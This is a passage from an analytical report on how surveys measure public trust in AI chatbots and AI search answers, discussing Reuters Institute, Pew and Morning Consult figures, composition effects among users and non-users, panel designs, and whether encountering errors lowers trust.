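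The other figures come from two projects of the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) gives the 20% and 44%. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the 72% and 75%, which describe people who had used AI for a particular purpose.

The 44% and 72% figures both concern news and describe people who use AI, and the same institute published them within five months of each other, yet they differ by 28 points. The projects cover different countries, which may explain some of the gap, but the questions probably explain more. A person asked about "news from AI chatbots" may think of everything that chatbots tell everyone, while a person asked about their own use remembers particular answers, most of which seemed fine. Readers would take a gap that large between two years as a major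 change in trust, so any comparison over time needs the same question and the same kind of respondent.

### The Reuters Institute's three surveys

The institute has surveyed the public about generative AI every year since 2024, with about 2,000 people per country. Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US took part every year, and three more countries joined in 2026. This should be the best series available.

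In 2024, people who had used AI to get information said whether they "trust or distrust the outputs" for each task. Fletcher and Nielsen report that most trusted them, more often "somewhat" than "strongly", but give no percentage. In 2026, 72% to 76% of users trusted AI, depending on the task, and only small minorities distrusted it. "Most" could mean 60% or 85%, so trust among users may have risen or fallen. A collapse is unlikely, though, because about three quarters still trusted the answers after two more years of publicity about hallucinations.

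The main trust figures from 2025 are not comparable with the 75% from 2026. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT. That figure measures trust in one brand as a share of the whole population, including the 27% who had never heard of ChatGPT and so could not say they trusted it. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that trust more than doubled in a year.

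In the published ranking, 29% of the public trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini, and 3% trusted Claude. Most of ChatGPT's lead comes from name recognition, since half of the public had not heard of Gemini and 93% had not heard of Claude. Among people who had heard of each brand, about 40% trusted ChatGPT, 36% trusted Gemini, and roughly 40% trusted Claude. A brand's trust figure can therefore rise for years just because more people learn its name. If everyone had heard of ChatGPT and trusted it at the same rate as those who already knew it, its figure would have been 40% instead of 29%.

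Simon and colleagues also found in 2025 that 50% of people who had seen AI-generated answers in search results trusted them. Many said they checked these answers on subjects such as health and politics. This single measurement can't show whether trust is rising or falling, but it is a useful baseline for later surveys.

The number of people who trust AI answers has certainly grown, because more people use them. In the six countries, the share of people who had used AI to answer factual questions in the past week rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. If three quarters of them trusted the answers in each year, the share of the population who asked AI factual questions and trusted the answers rose from about 4.5% to 13.5%. Three times as many people would then be exposed to a convincing mistake, even though the average user was no more trusting than before.

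### What has risen and what has fallen

Several organisations have repeated other questions. The polling company Morning Consult, which tracks opinions of AI brands, reports in its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened, while use continued to grow. Pew repeated two questions in August 2026, one about news, reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), and one about search, reported in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The figure for comfort with AI-made news comes from *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026).

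| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | | | | |
| Users who trust what AI gives them | "Most" (2024) | 72–76% (2026) | Unclear | Fletcher and Nielsen; Simon |
| **Companies** | | | | |
| Trust in the AI industry | Peak in October 2025 | Lower in the following months | Fell | Morning Consult |
| Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini outside English-speaking countries | A year earlier | Higher in nearly every country tracked | Rose | Morning Consult |
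| **Regulation** | | | | |
| Americans with little or no confidence in government regulation | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) | Confidence fell | Gottfried and colleagues |
| **AI-made news** | | | | |
| People comfortable with news made entirely by AI | 12% (2025) | 12% (2026) | Flat | Simon and colleagues |
| **Use and exposure** | | | | |
| Weekly use of a chatbot or similar tool, six countries | 34% (2025) | 51% (2026) | Rose | Simon and colleagues; Simon |
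| Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% (2025) | 15% (2026) | Rose | Haner |
| Americans who often see AI summaries in search results | 45% (2025) | 59% (2026) | Rose | Eddy |

Every measure of use or exposure has risen. Some measures of trust in companies and regulators have risen and others have fallen, and the only measure of trust in answers lacks a usable starting figure. A writer could accurately cite the table for a headline saying that trust in AI is rising or falling.

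Morning Consult found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year. Net trust is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, so it can fall even when more people trust the brand. For example, if trust in a brand rises from 20% to 30% while distrust rises from 10% to 25%, its net trust falls from 10 points to 5. Brands that are quickly becoming famous are especially likely to gain supporters and critics at the same time.

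A real fall in trust in AI's answers could also be part of a wider decline in trust in information. Torres found that the share of Americans with high trust in the federal government's information on health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026, and on elections from 22% to 13%. If trust in AI had dropped by ten points over the same period, the cause might have been growing suspicion of information in general rather than hallucinations. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people about other sources.

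Use can grow quickly even if trust doesn't. Simon reports that 64% of users named speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. But the Reuters Institute found that people use chatbots more in countries where trust in news from chatbots is higher, and that individuals who trust them are several times more likely to get news from them. These results are compatible because someone may need a minimum of trust before asking a chatbot at all, and then choose it over a search engine because it is quicker.

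### Trust can fall in both groups and stay the same overall

When less keen people start using AI, average trust among users can fall even though nobody's opinion has changed. This may have happened among developers, and it complicates every comparison of users over time. Average trust can even fall among users and non-users at once, if the new users trust AI less than existing users do but more than the remaining non-users do.

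The Reuters Institute found that about one person in ten uses chatbots for news, and that 44% of users and 17% of non-users trust the news chatbots give. In a town of 1,000 adults, that means 100 users, of whom 44 trust this news, and 900 non-users, of whom 153 do. Now suppose 100 of the non-users start using chatbots for news, that 30 of them trust it, and that nobody changes their opinion.

| | Before | After |
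|---|---|---|
| Users | 44 of 100 (44%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Non-users | 153 of 900 (17%) | 123 of 800 (15.4%) |
| Everyone | 197 of 1,000 (19.7%) | 197 of 1,000 (19.7%) |

The new users trust chatbots less than the existing users did but more than the remaining non-users, so average trust falls in both groups. Someone reporting on the town could truthfully say that trust had fallen among both users and non-users.

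The effect can also work in the other direction. If 80 of the 100 newcomers had trusted chatbots, trust among users would have risen to 62%, again without anyone changing their mind.

New users differ from existing ones. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, which reports on a repeated survey, found that use grew most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. It also found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to medical care. They may trust AI more because they have fewer alternatives, so if many of them start using chatbots for health questions, average trust among users could rise even if the answers are no more accurate.

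Surveying everyone, whether or not they use AI, avoids this problem because adoption alone can't change the total. But many respondents are then judging something they have never tried. Non-users make up about nine tenths of the Reuters Institute's sample, so the 20% mostly reflects chatbots' reputation among people who don't get news from them.

### Following the same people

Researchers can avoid both problems by surveying the same people every year in a panel study. They can then see who changed their mind, and whether that happened before or after the person's use of AI changed.

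Pew found that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year. All of the original 9% may have continued while another 6% joined them. But it is equally possible that 4% stopped, perhaps because of errors, and 10% started. The totals would be the same, even though chatbots would have lost nearly half of their regular news users.

Pew and AP-NORC are well placed to find out whether individual people's trust in AI answers has changed. Both recruit respondents from standing panels whose members answer many surveys, so some people may have answered the same question twice. But the published results compare one year's total with another's. The Reuters Institute also compares totals, using samples that match each country's mix of ages, regions and political views.

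A panel could also help explain why trust and use go together. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or come to trust them after using them without noticing any problems. Experience is probably building trust if it usually rises in the year after someone starts, whereas trust that was already high probably led to the use. Public surveys taken at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations. The experiments by Jones and colleagues followed individuals, but only through five conversations in one sitting.

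Panels have their own weaknesses. People drop out, and those who lose interest in AI may drop out first. Asking members about mistakes every year may also make them look for mistakes more than other people do.

### Can a survey show that errors reduced trust?

Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. About 35% of adults ever get news this way, so roughly one adult in five has this experience. Despite these errors, the share of adults who get news from chatbots grew in the same survey, although it might have grown faster without them.

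The 57% is the share of people who reported inaccuracies, not the share of answers that were wrong. Like developers' complaints about almost-right code, it can rise just because people use chatbots more. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong and a user spots half of those mistakes. If she asks 20 questions a month, she has about a 40% chance of spotting at least one. Then a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, and she likes it enough to ask 100 questions a month. Her chance of spotting at least one mistake rises to about 63%, so more people would report inaccuracies even though the chatbot had become more accurate.

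Errors may also keep people away from chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that a majority of non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was the most common major reason. Surveys of users leave out people who avoid or quit chatbots because of errors, so they show higher trust than they would if everyone had to use the tools. A wave of hallucinations could even raise average trust among users if it drove away the people who trusted AI least.

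The closest evidence linking trust to knowledge of AI's faults comes from an AI literacy test in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, which drew on 52 true-or-false statements. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those who scored higher used and trusted AI slightly less, and knowing about AI's limitations accounted for this. The result, reported by Simon and colleagues in 2026, gives some reason to think that understanding hallucination makes people more cautious. But people who already distrusted AI may have been more inclined to read about its limitations, and the survey can't show which came first.

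A staggered product launch would give better evidence. By March 2026, Google had introduced its AI search summaries in every country in the Reuters Institute's global news survey except France. Researchers could measure trust in France before and after a launch there, and compare the change with that in countries without a new launch, to learn how exposure to AI answers affects trust. To isolate the effect of errors, they would also need to find out which people had received wrong answers, for example by checking a sample of their searches.

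People may not report accurately whether they have seen AI answers. In the 2025 survey, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, although Google, which has about 89% of the French search market, did not yet offer AI summaries there. Some had presumably used another search engine, but others may have mistaken an ordinary search result for an AI answer.

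Context limits are even harder to study through surveys. The published results on trust from these surveys don't separate errors caused by long documents or conversations from other errors, and most people would struggle to tell them apart. The tenant whose summary left out the clause about selling the building could truthfully tell Pew that she had never come across inaccurate information and that she trusted the answers she got.
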